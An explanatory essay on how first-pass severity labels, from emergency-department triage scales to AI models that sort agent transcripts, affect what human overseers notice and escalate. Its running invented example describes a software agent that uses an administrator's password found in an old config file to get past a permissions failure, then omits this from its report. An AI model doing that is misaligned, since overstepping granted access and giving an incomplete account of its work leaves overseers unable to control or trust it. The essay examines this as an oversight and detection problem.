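# How AI Severity Labels Shape What Human Overseers Notice and Escalate

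## First-pass severity labels and the path from signal to escalation

Triage is the sorting of cases by urgency before anyone has dealt with them in full. Hospitals triage patients, and companies that run AI systems triage records of what those systems do, such as flagged conversations, incident reports and transcripts of software agents at work. Each patient or record is a signal, meaning something that may need a safety response. The overseer is the person responsible for reviewing signals, and can escalate them by passing them to someone with the authority or means to act. A signal's first-pass label is the severity level it carries before the overseer examines it. When a model supplies that level, the practice is called AI pre-triage.

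Triage exists because there are more signals than people can attend to. The CDC's annual *National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey* estimates that Americans made about 155 million visits to emergency departments in 2022. The median wait to see a clinician was 16 minutes, but a long tail raised the mean to 38. Patients waited an hour or more in some 24 million visits, and six hours or more in about 900,000. *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding*, a systematic review from January 2026, attributes crowding to an imbalance between patient demand and hospital resources, made worse by admitted patients who occupy emergency beds until a ward has room. *Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index*, a 2025 review, notes that staff and equipment have not kept pace with the rise in emergency treatment. Sorting patients determines who waits but doesn't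 add beds.

### The Emergency Severity Index

The main American triage scale is the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which the emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised in 1998. A triage nurse uses it to place each arriving patient in one of five levels. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) estimates that 94% of US emergency departments use the ESI, while *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of over 70%.

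| Level | What puts a patient there | Example from the handbook |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs a lifesaving intervention now | Anaphylaxis; cardiac arrest |
| 2 | High risk of getting worse, new confusion, or severe pain or distress | Signs of a stroke; fever in a patient on chemotherapy |
| 3 | Stable, will need two or more kinds of resource | Painful, swollen lower leg after a 12-hour car trip |
| 4 | Stable, will need one kind | Sore throat that calls for a culture |
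| 5 | Stable, will need none | Lost inhaler, no symptoms, wants a new prescription |

The nurse assigns the level by asking four questions in a fixed order. The first is whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention, and the second is whether the situation is high-risk. If both answers are no, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the patient will use before a clinician can decide where they go next. Two blood tests count as one kind, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Finally, the nurse checks the patient's vital signs and may raise the level based on them.

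Levels 1 and 2 of the scale describe danger, while levels 3 to 5 describe the expected workload for patients the nurse has judged stable. A reader who sees only a number between 1 and 5 could therefore easily mistake a "3" for moderate danger. ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, makes the related criticism that the choice among the lower three levels takes little account of the risk of a bad outcome.

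In one of the handbook's worked examples of these questions, a 28-year-old woman arrives with pain across her abdomen and tells the nurse that her last period was eight weeks ago. She doesn't need resuscitation, so she is not a level 1. The Emergency Nurses Association doesn't assign her level 2 at the second question either. That is debatable, because it elsewhere lists a possible ectopic pregnancy (one growing outside the womb) among the situations that warrant level 2. She would need blood tests and a scan, which count as two kinds of resource, so she is placed at level 3. The nurse then finds that her heart rate is 120 beats a minute and her breathing rate is 22 breaths a minute, above the adult limits of 100 and 20, and that her blood pressure is 92 over 50. The nurse moves her up to level 2 because she may be bleeding internally from a ruptured ectopic pregnancy.

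Custom partly determines what happens after a nurse assigns a level. The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales set a maximum wait for a physician at each level, but ESI does not. At level 2, the triage nurse would usually alert the charge nurse or the treatment-area staff before turning to the next patient. Patients with high-acuity labels see a physician within minutes, according to ACEP Now, and departments often send those with low-acuity labels to a separate, quicker stream. Level 3 patients, who make up 50 to 70% of the total, have an uncertain course and long waits. This woman's pulse and breathing rate moved her out of that group, the most crowded in the department. By the time a physician sees her, a colleague has already called her high-risk.

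### Undertriage, overtriage and who decides what was right

If the nurse had skipped the vital signs and left her at level 3, that would have been undertriage, which means assigning a lower severity than the signal warrants. Overtriage means assigning a higher one. Undertriage can leave a critically ill patient in the waiting room while their condition worsens. *Adult Triage in the Emergency Department*, a 2025 paper, explains that overtriage also causes delays, because less urgent patients fill the treatment places and sicker ones cannot get in.

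Sensitivity is the share of severe cases that a person or system identifies as severe. Sax and colleagues found that nurses at 21 hospitals in Northern California had a sensitivity of about 66%, meaning they put about 66 of every 100 critically ill patients in level 1 or 2. A department could reach 100% by putting every patient in level 1, so sensitivity means little without a count of overtriage.

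Deciding which cases were truly severe also requires a reference standard, the judgement or outcome against which someone scores a label as right or wrong. Sax and colleagues built theirs from hospital records of what happened to each patient after triage. They count a level 2 label as undertriage if the patient received a lifesaving intervention, such as a blood transfusion, within an hour of arrival. Suppose the 28-year-old is indeed bleeding and gets a transfusion after forty minutes. Sax and colleagues would count the level 2 label as an error, even though the handbook teaches it as the correct answer. The handbook's answer is based on what the nurse could see at the desk, whereas Sax and colleagues compare the label with what the patient turned out to need. Both standards are defensible, but they give different error rates for the same nurse.

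### Filtering, ordering and framing

In an invented case from AI oversight, a company has a software agent work through a backlog of failed database updates overnight. The agent is a language model that can run commands by itself. One update fails because the agent's account lacks permission. The agent searches the file system, finds an administrator's password in an old configuration file, logs in with it and completes the update. Its morning report lists every update as complete but doesn't mention the password. The search and the login are two of the four hundred steps in the transcript.

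Before anyone opens this transcript, a second model labels it "low", "moderate" or "high". Suppose the label is "low", perhaps because the task was legitimate and nothing broke, but the company's head of security would call it "high" after an hour with the full text. We use the head of security's judgement as the reference standard here, so the model has undertriaged the transcript.

If the safety team opens only what the model has labelled "moderate" or "high", nobody reads this one. It joins the low pile, the signals whose labels are too low for them to get prompt review, or any review. The label has acted as a filter, and the reviewers' skill makes no difference because none of them saw the transcript. Emergency departments are only a weak parallel, since a patient at level 5 still sits in the waiting room, where a nurse may notice them getting worse and raise the level, while a transcript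 in the low pile shows no new signs that would prompt a second look.

A better-staffed team might read every transcript, with the label determining the order and "high" transcripts coming first. A reviewer who gets to Monday night's transcript on Friday sees exactly what happened, but by then the agent has been able to use an administrator's password for three more nights.

Framing is the label's effect on how a reviewer reads the transcript, and it is the only one of the three effects that works through the reviewer's judgement. If two reviewers receive the transcript at the same hour, one copy labelled "low" and the other "high", the first expects routine activity and may assume that the agent was supposed to have that password. The second looks for whatever earned the label, stops at the login and checks whose account it was. Psychologists would call one form of this effect anchoring,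 which is adjusting too little from an initial piece of information when later evidence arrives. A related hazard is automation bias, or over-reliance on an automated output. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) argues from cases in driving, aviation and air defence that this bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable people into obvious errors.

Much of a label's usefulness also comes from framing. When a triage nurse asks for a bed for a level-1 patient, the charge nurse knows without further explanation that the patient is unstable. The Emergency Nurses Association counts this common language among the scale's benefits. Framing becomes a problem when the label is wrong and the listener has no other source of information, or has one but reads it less carefully.

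Distinguishing these effects matters for fixing them, because hiding the label from reviewers can reduce its influence on how they read a transcript but does nothing for transcripts they never open. Some of that influence may remain even then, because reviewers who know the queue is sorted from most to least severe can guess a transcript's label from its position.

American regulators have drawn similar lines for software that sorts medical scans. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), an order that grew out of an application by the company Viz.ai, covers programs that notify chosen clinicians when a time-sensitive scan is ready for review. These programs do not filter scans out of the reading queue or mark any spot in the image. The FDA's *Product Classification* entry for them adds that they provide no information from the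 image analysis beyond the triage or notification itself. They therefore order scans with as little framing as possible, though a radiologist who gets an alert still knows that the software found something.

The FDA also lists the risks. The software may fail to prioritise a scan that shows disease, which delays treatment. An alert for one patient may delay the reading of other patients' scans. Clinicians may also treat the alert as a diagnosis, which is a framing problem. The agency requires performance testing and written information for users to address all of these risks. Testing can establish how often the software flags the right scans and how much sooner clinicians open them. A written warning against using an alert as a diagnosis is a much weaker safeguard, because it doesn't measure how the alert changes a radiologist's reading.

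### Surfaced, noticed, escalated

Three things must happen before anyone acts on a severe signal. It must surface, meaning that it reaches an overseer in time. The overseer must then notice what is in it and escalate it. For the woman with abdominal pain, a physician must get to her bedside, suspect the rupture and call a surgeon. For the transcript, a reviewer must open it, see what the agent did with the password and call the head of security, who can cancel the password and suspend the agent.

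A failure at any of these points looks the same from outside, because something serious happened and nobody responded, but the remedies have little in common. If the transcript never reached a reviewer, the team can improve the labelling model, lower the severity threshold for review, or read a random sample of the transcripts labelled low severity, but training the reviewers will not help. If a reviewer opened the transcript and missed the login, more time per transcript might help, as might a pointer to unusual steps or a first reading without the label. If the reviewer saw the login but was unsure whether it justified waking somebody up, and so did not escalate it, the team needs a written criterion, a named person to call, and managers who do not punish false alarms. Emergency nurses face a similar pressure when colleagues urge them to downgrade a patient because the department is full,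 a habit that the Emergency Nurses Association calls "dangerous but not uncommon". To know which remedy applies, a team needs records of whether and when someone opened each signal, and what that person concluded.

The share of severe transcripts that get escalated is the product of the rates at each step. In a hypothetical example, a model labels 70 of 100 severe transcripts "moderate" or "high", and the team reads only those. Reviewers notice the problem in 80% of the transcripts they read, or 56, and escalate 90% of those, or about 50. If they noticed every problem, they would escalate 63. If they also escalated everything they noticed, they would escalate 70, the maximum given the model's sensitivity.

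The team could also open the low pile. If reviewers read those 30 transcripts as well as they read the others, they would escalate about 22 more, for a total of 72. But the wrong "low" label that kept these transcripts from being read also makes them harder to recognise once opened. If the label cuts the share reviewers notice from 80% to 50%, they would escalate only 13 or 14 of the 30, for a total of about 64.

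## How accurate emergency triage is, and how that is measured

The finding that nurses recognise about 66% of critically ill patients comes from a study by Sax and colleagues of 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. They judged that nurses had chosen the wrong level in 32.2% of those visits, undertriaging 3.3% and overtriaging 28.9%.

Much of that third is less serious than it sounds. Sax and colleagues count a level 3 label as overtriage if the patient used only one kind of resource, so they record an error when a nurse expects a blood test and an X-ray but the physician skips the X-ray. They also leave out stitches and specialist consultations, which the hospitals' records didn't reliably show, so a patient who needed an X-ray and stitches would appear to have used only one kind of resource. Since nurses put 61.4% of all patients in level 3, small miscounts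 at its lower edge add up to a lot of overtriage.

Sax and colleagues also counted the errors they considered meaningful. They counted overtriage as meaningful if a patient at level 2 or 3 went home without using any resources, which happened in 373,958 visits (7%). Meaningful undertriage, which mainly meant that a patient at level 3 or 4 needed a critical intervention, occurred in 57,794 visits (1.1%). By this stricter count, nurses made a meaningful error in about one visit in twelve.

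### How 3.3% undertriage fits with 65.9% sensitivity

Nurses can miss a third of the critically ill and still have an undertriage rate of 3.3%, because the two figures have different denominators. The undertriage rate is a share of all patients, most of whom are not in danger, while sensitivity is measured only among the few who needed a life-stabilising intervention, such as help with breathing or a critical drug.

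The published figures imply that roughly 32 of every 1,000 patients needed one. Nurses put 21 of those in level 1 or 2 and the other 11 in levels 3 to 5. Those 11 are 1.1% of all patients, but 34% of those who needed one, the group it is most important to identify at triage. A department that reports only the 1.1% could go years without anyone noticing that about a third of this group is missed.

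The two figures also cover slightly different errors. Besides the 11, the 33 undertriaged patients in every 1,000 include milder cases, such as a level 5 patient who needed a single test. They also include level 2 patients like the woman with the suspected ruptured pregnancy. Her early transfusion would make her undertriaged in the 3.3% but correctly identified in the 65.9%.

The most common undertriage error was assigning level 3 to a patient who should have been at level 2. In nearly 12,000 of these visits, the patient received concentrated dextrose, a treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of those patients were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, drugs that lower blood sugar. Some may have become ill only after triage, but a medication list would have given the nurse a reason to worry. Undertriage varied threefold across departments, and overtriage varied 2.5-fold.

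### Differences by race and age

After adjusting for other characteristics, Sax and colleagues found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients, and a 4.6% higher relative risk of overtriage. The difference in undertriage risk between Black men and White women was 41%. Before adjustment, nurses undertriaged 4.0% of Black patients and 3.1% of White patients, an absolute difference of 0.9 percentage points.

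Higher rates of both undertriage and overtriage among Black patients suggest that the label carries less information about them. If nurses only took Black patients less seriously, undertriage would go up and overtriage would go down. This interpretation assumes that Black and White patients with the same illness get the same care after triage, because the method uses that care to judge whether the label was right. If physicians ordered fewer tests for Black patients, the method would overstate their overtriage and miss some of their undertriage.

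Triage was less accurate for children than for adults. *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), by the same group, covered 1,016,816 visits by children to the 21 departments. Nurses chose the right level in 34.1% of visits, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%. Undertriage was more common among boys, children aged six or older, children with other illnesses, and Asian, Black and Hispanic children. The researchers wrote that the scale had "poor sensitivity" for critically ill children, according to the medical news site MDedge.

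The scale seems especially poor at separating children in mental distress by urgency. ALiEM, an education site for emergency physicians, summarises a 2026 study by Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues in which nurses put 83.5% of children's behavioural-health visits in level 2. When almost every child has the same label, the next clinician can't use it to decide whom to see first. The odds of undertriage were still 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children.

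### What a wrong level costs the patient

The average delay in care is short. In *Association Between Emergency Department Undertriage or Overtriage With Timeliness of Care*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2026) returned to the adult visits and found that undertriaged high-acuity patients waited 8 minutes longer for care than correctly labelled ones. Overtriaged low-acuity patients waited 3 minutes longer than other low-acuity patients and spent 42 minutes longer in the department, probably because they missed the quick stream for minor cases.

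In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied 5,929 patients who had bleeding around the brain, a tear in the wall of the aorta, or a type of heart attack that requires immediate reopening of an artery. Nurses had undertriaged 36.7% of them.

| Emergency | Step | Right level | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain | Order for a head scan | 12.8 min | 15.2 min |
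| | Order for blood-pressure drugs | 85.0 min | 118.3 min |
| Torn aorta | Order for a chest scan | 37.2 min | 46.1 min |
| | Order for a beta-blocker | 30.7 min | 48.3 min |
| | Departure from the emergency department | 295 min | 359 min |

The extra hour for patients with a torn aorta is the most worrying figure, because earlier studies put the death rate for tears near the heart at 0.5 to 2% per hour after symptoms begin. The delay in blood-pressure drugs for bleeding around the brain is harder to interpret, because physicians disagree about how much lowering blood pressure helps these patients.

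For heart attacks, the label made almost no difference to how soon a heart tracing was ordered. The median time was under 5 minutes for both undertriaged and correctly triaged patients, and the two medians were within a minute of each other. In all 21 departments, a protocol has the triage nurse arrange a rapid tracing for patients who may be having a heart attack, whatever their triage level. Sax and colleagues think this protocol probably overrides the label. If they are right, a quick check that doesn't wait for the label can remove most of the harm of a wrong one, at least where staff know which symptoms should prompt the check.

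These comparisons are between patients who may differ in ways the records don't capture. For example, undertriaged patients often have puzzling illnesses, which take longer to diagnose under any label. Chan and Gruber (2020), in *Provider Discretion and Variation in Resource Allocation*, instead relied on chance partly determining which emergency department a patient goes to. They collected waiting times and triage nurses' assessments from 108 departments and found a "striking rate" of what they call inversions, in which a sicker patient waits longer than a healthier one. Inversions appeared whether they judged sickness by later outcomes or by information available beforehand. The second result is stronger evidence of inaccurate triage because it doesn't depend on hindsight.

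In an earlier conference paper, *Triage Judgments in the Emergency Department* (2019), the same economists, Chan and Gruber, argue that automated systems should imitate good human decisions instead of the average ones they usually imitate. A model that perfectly reproduced these nurses' triage levels would also reproduce their 66% sensitivity.

### Labels that influence their own reference standard

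The California figures judge a triage label by the care the patient went on to receive, but that care depends partly on the label. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* (Hinson, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) cites evidence that a patient's triage level influences physicians' decisions about tests and hospital admission. Suppose a nurse gives level 3 to a man who needs only an examination. The physician sees the label, expects a more complicated case, and orders blood tests and a scan to be safe. The man has then used two kinds of resource, so level 3 looks correct in the records. A woman who wrongly gets level 5 may go to the quick stream, where a clinician orders nothing and sends her home, and her label looks correct too. In both cases the label has influenced the reference standard used to judge it, so it looks more accurate than it was.

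Contamination can also cause a correct label to be counted as wrong. In the study of three emergencies, Sax and colleagues checked 50 records by hand. They agreed with the computed classification for over 95% of the patients it had classed as undertriaged or correctly triaged, but for fewer than half of those it had classed as overtriaged. Some of the supposedly overtriaged patients were having heart attacks that ambulance crews had already diagnosed. Nurses rightly gave them level 1, but they went through the department so fast that nobody there had time to perform a critical intervention, so the method recorded level 1 as too high. Sax and colleagues dropped the overtriaged group from that analysis.

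The method did better in an earlier check, in which eight clinicians read 200 randomly chosen records without first seeing the computed verdicts. Their own readings agreed with the verdicts in 96% of cases. But the same eight clinicians had written the definitions, so their agreement shows that the computer applied the definitions as they intended. It is weaker evidence that other clinicians would accept those definitions.

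Hinson and colleagues used a different standard, the treating physician's rating. They studied 96,071 visits to a hospital in Porto Alegre, Brazil, where the physician enters a second ESI level at the end of each visit. They grouped the five levels into high, moderate and low, and found that nurse and physician disagreed in 17% of visits. Undertriaged patients were admitted more often and had more critical outcomes than patients whose lower label the physician agreed with, which Hinson and colleagues take as validation of the physician's score. But the physician already knew whether the patient had been admitted when entering that score, and had also treated the patient under the nurse's label.

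In *Triage accuracy and causes of mistriage* (Moon, Shim and colleagues, 2019), three triage experts decided the true level for 1,267 Korean patients from their records. Experts who re-rate a case don't have to count tests, so they avoid part of the contamination, but they depend on what the first nurse chose to record. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* instead judged the ESI by which unit 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness ended up in. Measured by admission to critical care, the ESI's mistriage rate was 66.8%, nearly all of it overtriage. The mistriage rates of 17%, 32% and 67% for the same scale come from different patients and different standards, so nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to the nurses.

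Canadian data suggest that treating the scale's own rules as the standard, and counting every departure from them as an error, would penalise good judgement. Physician's Weekly describes an evaluation of 229,744 patients in which software assigned each patient a level on the Canadian triage scale and nurses could change it. They changed 8.5% of the levels, usually upwards. Among the visits they changed, patients the nurses placed in the two lowest levels had fewer deaths, intensive-care consultations and admissions than patients the software would have placed there. The nurses had apparently noticed something that the rules left out. Some of this difference may have arisen because staff acted on the nurse's level, but that explains admissions more easily than deaths.

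### When an AI's apparent benefit depends on who scores it

Experiments on AI advice face the same difficulty, because someone has to decide when the advice was right. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) asked 51 Hungarian high-school students whether each of 50 knee X-rays showed osteoarthritis. Each student judged the X-rays twice, four weeks apart, once alone and once with advice from an AI classifier. The researchers chose the images so that the classifier's answers matched the labels from a public repository on 35 of the 50. Measured against those labels, the AI's advice raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% (p = 0.002).

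A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the same X-rays without seeing the repository's labels, the AI's output or one another's grades. After discussing their disagreements, they put 23 of the 50 images in a doubtful grade between healthy and arthritic. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.178). Of these 27 images, 21 showed arthritis, so a student who answered "arthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%, and the higher scores therefore don't show that the students had been good at the task.

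Most of the lost benefit came from the 23 doubtful images. On those, seeing the AI's answer changed 116 of the students' answers from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong, judged by the repository's labels. The classifier had learned from other X-rays in the same repository. On images the panel couldn't classify, it moved students towards the repository's answer, and scoring against the repository's labels counted this as an improvement. Baltay and colleagues also kept all 50 images and counted the doubtful ones either all as healthy or all as arthritic, but found no significant gain either way.

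In two of the other images, which are closer to the problem of oversight, the repository and the classifier both labelled the knees healthy, but the panel saw arthritis. Students agreed with the classifier 51 times on these images. All 51 answers count as justified trust in the AI when scored against the repository's labels, but as over-reliance when scored against the panel's grades. Similarly, a reviewer who accepts a model's wrong "low" label would get credit for good judgement if the people who wrote the reference labels had missed the same problem.

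The experiment was small and the students had no medical training, so it doesn't show how much radiologists would gain from such a tool. It also doesn't show that the help was worthless. Baltay and colleagues compared each student's answers immediately before and after seeing the AI's, and found a slight gain even on the 27 clear images, where students corrected 61 answers and changed 40 from right to wrong. The panel is also an uncertain standard. Before discussion, its agreement on the full scale had a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Its grades were also more severe on average than the repository's, and Baltay and colleagues accept that this could explain much of the disagreement. They conclude that the result changed with the expert standard, but they don't claim to know which standard is right.

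### Partial verification

When a reference standard is doubtful, the natural remedy is to have better-placed experts re-examine the cases where it disagrees with the model. Which cases are selected then matters a great deal. Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026), in *From Days to Minutes*, tested an AI agent that reads the blood pressure, blood oxygen and weight measurements patients take at home. The agent looks through the patient's records and assigns each reading one of four levels: emergency, urgent, monitor or not an issue. Six clinicians graded the same 500 readings, with three clinicians grading each one, and their majority vote served as the reference standard. All three clinicians differed on 33 readings. On the rest, the agent chose a higher level than the majority 105 times and a lower one 38 times.

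The clinicians' votes were not a firm basis for treating these as errors, because any two clinicians agreed on a reading's level about 60% of the time and their median time per reading ranged from 7 to 28 seconds. Kim and colleagues therefore had two physicians re-grade the 17 readings that the agent had placed at least two levels above the majority. Working separately, one physician agreed with the majority on two readings and the other on one. After discussion, they agreed with the majority on none, and Kim and colleagues report that all 17 escalations were defensible.

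The physicians could see the agent's full reasoning and the earlier votes while they graded, so their agreement with the agent was not independent. The paper's methods section limits their review to these 17 cases, a small part of the disagreement, although the abstract says that all the overtriage cases underwent independent adjudication. Two language models, one of which also powers the agent, sorted all 105 cases by clinical pattern but did not judge who was right.

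Kim and colleagues describe no such review of the 38 undertriaged readings. The clinicians considered twelve of these urgent or an emergency, but the agent put them in the bottom two levels. A working system would treat those twelve as low priority, so a second look would matter most for them. Some might have turned out to be the clinicians' mistakes, which would have counted in the agent's favor.

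This is partial verification, in which experts check only some of the results and the model's output affects which ones. Re-examining only overtriage could show that some of the agent's apparent false alarms were justified, but it could not reveal an emergency the agent had missed. The review also covered none of the 311 readings that both the agent and the majority put in the bottom two levels. Yet the two physicians ended up grading all 17 of their cases above the majority's level, including nine that the majority had called "not an issue". If the clinicians underrated those cases, they may have underrated some of the 311 as well.

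If 5% of the 311 readings (about 16) were in fact urgent, the agent's sensitivity for urgent and emergency readings would fall from 88.5% (92 of 104) to about 77% (92 of 120). Sensitivity also dropped, to 80%, when Kim and colleagues applied a stricter standard that used the highest level any of the three clinicians had chosen.

The paper's comparison of the agent with individual clinicians has a related weakness. The agent found 97.5% of emergencies and the clinicians found 60%. Kim and colleagues scored each clinician against the two others who had graded the same reading, and excluded every reading on which those two disagreed. This removed between 36 and 46% of each clinician's readings, so the comparison gives little evidence of how the agent or the clinicians handle ambiguous ones. The company that runs the agent funded and conducted the study, and all six clinicians who set the standard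 are among the paper's authors.

None of this shows that the agent misses many emergencies. Physicians could have estimated how many it misses by re-grading the 38 undertriaged readings and a random sample of the 311, without seeing the level the agent assigned or its reasoning.

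## Undertriage of rare severe cases

Re-grading a random sample would work for the 311 home readings that both the agent and the clinicians placed in the bottom two levels. If 5% of them were urgent, a sample of 100 would almost certainly contain a few. The same check works badly when severe signals are much rarer, as they may well be among the records of AI systems.

Suppose a company's AI systems produce 100,000 signals in a month, 20 of them severe. A model sorts them with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, meaning that it flags 90% of the severe signals and correctly leaves 98% of the harmless ones unflagged.

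| | Severe | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 2,000 | 2,018 |
| Low pile | 2 | 97,980 | 97,982 |
| All signals | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

The model helps reviewers a great deal, because about one in 112 flagged signals is severe, compared with about one in 5,000 unsorted signals.

The model's overall accuracy barely measures how well it detects severe signals. A program that labelled everything "low" would be right 99.98% of the time, against 98% for this model, but would find no severe signals. If the model's sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, it would miss eight more severe signals a month, but its accuracy would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Because severe signals are rare, both the model and people have few to learn from. A month of records contains 20 severe examples to train the model on, and a person who read 1,000 unsorted signals a month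 would see a severe one about every five months.

### Auditing the low pile

A careful team might read 1,000 randomly chosen signals from the low-severity pile each month. That sample has about a 2% chance of including at least one of the two severe signals. The team would have to read about 28,700 signals for a 50% chance of finding at least one, and about 76,000 for a 95% chance.

The audit will therefore nearly always find no severe signals, but that result rules out very little. If 0.3% of the low pile were severe, a sample of 1,000 would still contain no severe signals about 5% of the time. So the team can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which would allow nearly 300 severe signals in the pile. A model that caught 18 severe signals and missed nearly 300 would have a sensitivity of about 6%, and the audit would barely distinguish it from the model in the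 example.

Audits are much more useful when errors are common. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates case review in the main US food-assistance programme, where wrong payments are far more frequent than 20 in 100,000. If the AI's detection rate is assumed to be low, 17 jurisdictions reach the target when reviewers check only the cases it flags, and 25 reach it when ordinary review of unflagged cases continues. If the AI catches every error it can detect, those counts rise only to 21 and 27, because the simulation assumes that it cannot detect some types of error at all.

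That last assumption is the best reason to keep auditing the low-severity pile even when severe signals are rare. A team could raise its yield by reading the signals the model scored just below the flagging threshold, but it would miss any severe signal the model scored as entirely harmless. A random sample has the same small chance of including that signal as any other.

### From 20 severe signals to 10 escalations

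Suppose reviewers notice the problem in 80% of the severe signals they open and escalate 70% of the ones they notice. Of the 20 severe signals, 18 surface, and reviewers notice about 14 and escalate about 10, or half (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5).

Reviewers opened eight of the ten lost signals, and only two are in the low pile. A perfect model would therefore raise the number of escalations only from 10 to about 11, so a company that spends its whole budget on the model is addressing the smallest source of its losses. Even that estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers would do as well on the two extra signals as on the rest, and a severe signal that the model rates low may well look ordinary to a person too.

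### Emergencies that look ordinary

The best-known recent test of an AI system on rare severe cases concerns ChatGPT Health, a service that OpenAI launched in January 2026 to give the public health guidance, including how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began testing it two days after the launch. They wrote 30 cases from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. Three physicians independently placed each version on a four-level scale:

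- A: home care, with no appointment needed
- B: an appointment in the coming weeks
- C: a medical visit within 24 to 48 hours
- D: the emergency department, immediately

Half of the 60 versions had a single right answer, and half were borderline cases for which the physicians accepted two neighbouring levels. The researchers ran each version 16 times, for a total of 960 responses, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient had trouble getting to care, and whether the patient passed on a misleading remark, such as a friend's opinion that it was nothing serious.

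When a case had only one correct triage level, ChatGPT Health chose it 93% of the time at level B and 77% at level C, but only 35% at level A and 48% at level D, the emergency level. It undertriaged the other 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), always to level C.

The 64 responses cover just two illnesses. One is a worsening asthma attack, which accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours despite four uses of a rescue inhaler. In the version with test results, the carbon dioxide in the patient's blood is slightly raised, which ChatGPT Health correctly described as an early sign of poor ventilation. It then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The other illness is diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acid builds up in the blood for lack of insulin. ChatGPT Health treated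 the patient's stable kidney function and ability to sip fluids as reassuring signs.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested ChatGPT Health on four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), and it got all 128 responses right. They conclude that it recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger lies in how the illness will progress. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a smaller share of cases. The chatbots undertriaged psychiatric emergencies in 23 of 415 responses (5.5%). In those responses, they often recognised that the patient was deteriorating badly, but justified a slower assessment by citing the absence of suicidal intent, violence or another standard marker. A model that labels the stolen-password transcript "low" because nothing broke would make the same kind of mistake.

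The misleading remarks had a narrower effect than the paper's abstract may suggest. In borderline cases, they raised the share of responses with a shifted recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. Some of the remarks were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care. Of the 32 shifts that followed a remark, 30 stayed within the range that the physicians considered acceptable. For urgent and emergency cases with one right answer, the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports undertriage in 20 of 112 responses without a remark and 15 of 112 with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The test shows that a friend's reassurance can change the recommendation in a borderline case, but it doesn't show that reassurance leads to undertriage of a clear emergency.

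### How much of the 52% comes from the test

In the published reviews of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, one referee objected that the emergencies covered only two conditions. The referee also argued that 960 responses don't really amount to 960 tests if the system's answers barely change across 16 variants. The researchers had added the textbook emergencies in response to earlier criticism, and the referee thought these made the system look better than it had in the first draft. Another referee doubted that people with true emergencies would consult a chatbot. The researchers replied that some will, since the service is free, always available and accepts urgent questions.

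OpenAI objected to the test's format. Its spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold", and the company pointed out to Medical Economics that the service can ask follow-up questions. The test prompt did forbid follow-up questions, and it required the answer to be a single letter from A to D.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, measured how much this matters. They took one variant of each of the 60 versions and put it to six leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. They used either the original wording or a rewrite in a patient's voice with the same facts, and asked for either a letter or an ordinary written answer. Two language models then converted the written answers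 to letters. On the same four emergency versions, undertriage varied threefold:

| Wording of the case | Letter | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's voice | 21% | 50% |

Every written answer to the rewritten cases that counted as "undertriaged" had recommended same-day care and was scored as a C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't test. None of the four letters fits that plan. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the 52% is not a stable property of leading models. They concede that, because each format produced a new answer, their design cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored.

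This criticism matters more for a chatbot than for AI pre-triage. A consumer can reply to the chatbot, but a model that sorts a queue usually has to choose one level from whatever the record contains, as the letter format required. The columns for written answers show information that a label can leave out. If a system stores only "24 to 48 hours" and drops the instruction to go at once if ketones are high, the next person to see the case doesn't learn that it might be an emergency.

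The six models seldom sent the asthma patient without test results to the emergency department in any format. They did so in 4 of 12 runs with the original prompt, 2 of 12 with the patient's wording and a letter answer, and none of 12 with a written answer. But the physician who audited the replication did not agree that the asthma cases had to be emergencies, and with so few severe cases, one disputed reference label can determine the main result. If the physician is right, 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 errors are in doubt, leaving only five errors in 32 responses about ketoacidosis as evidence.

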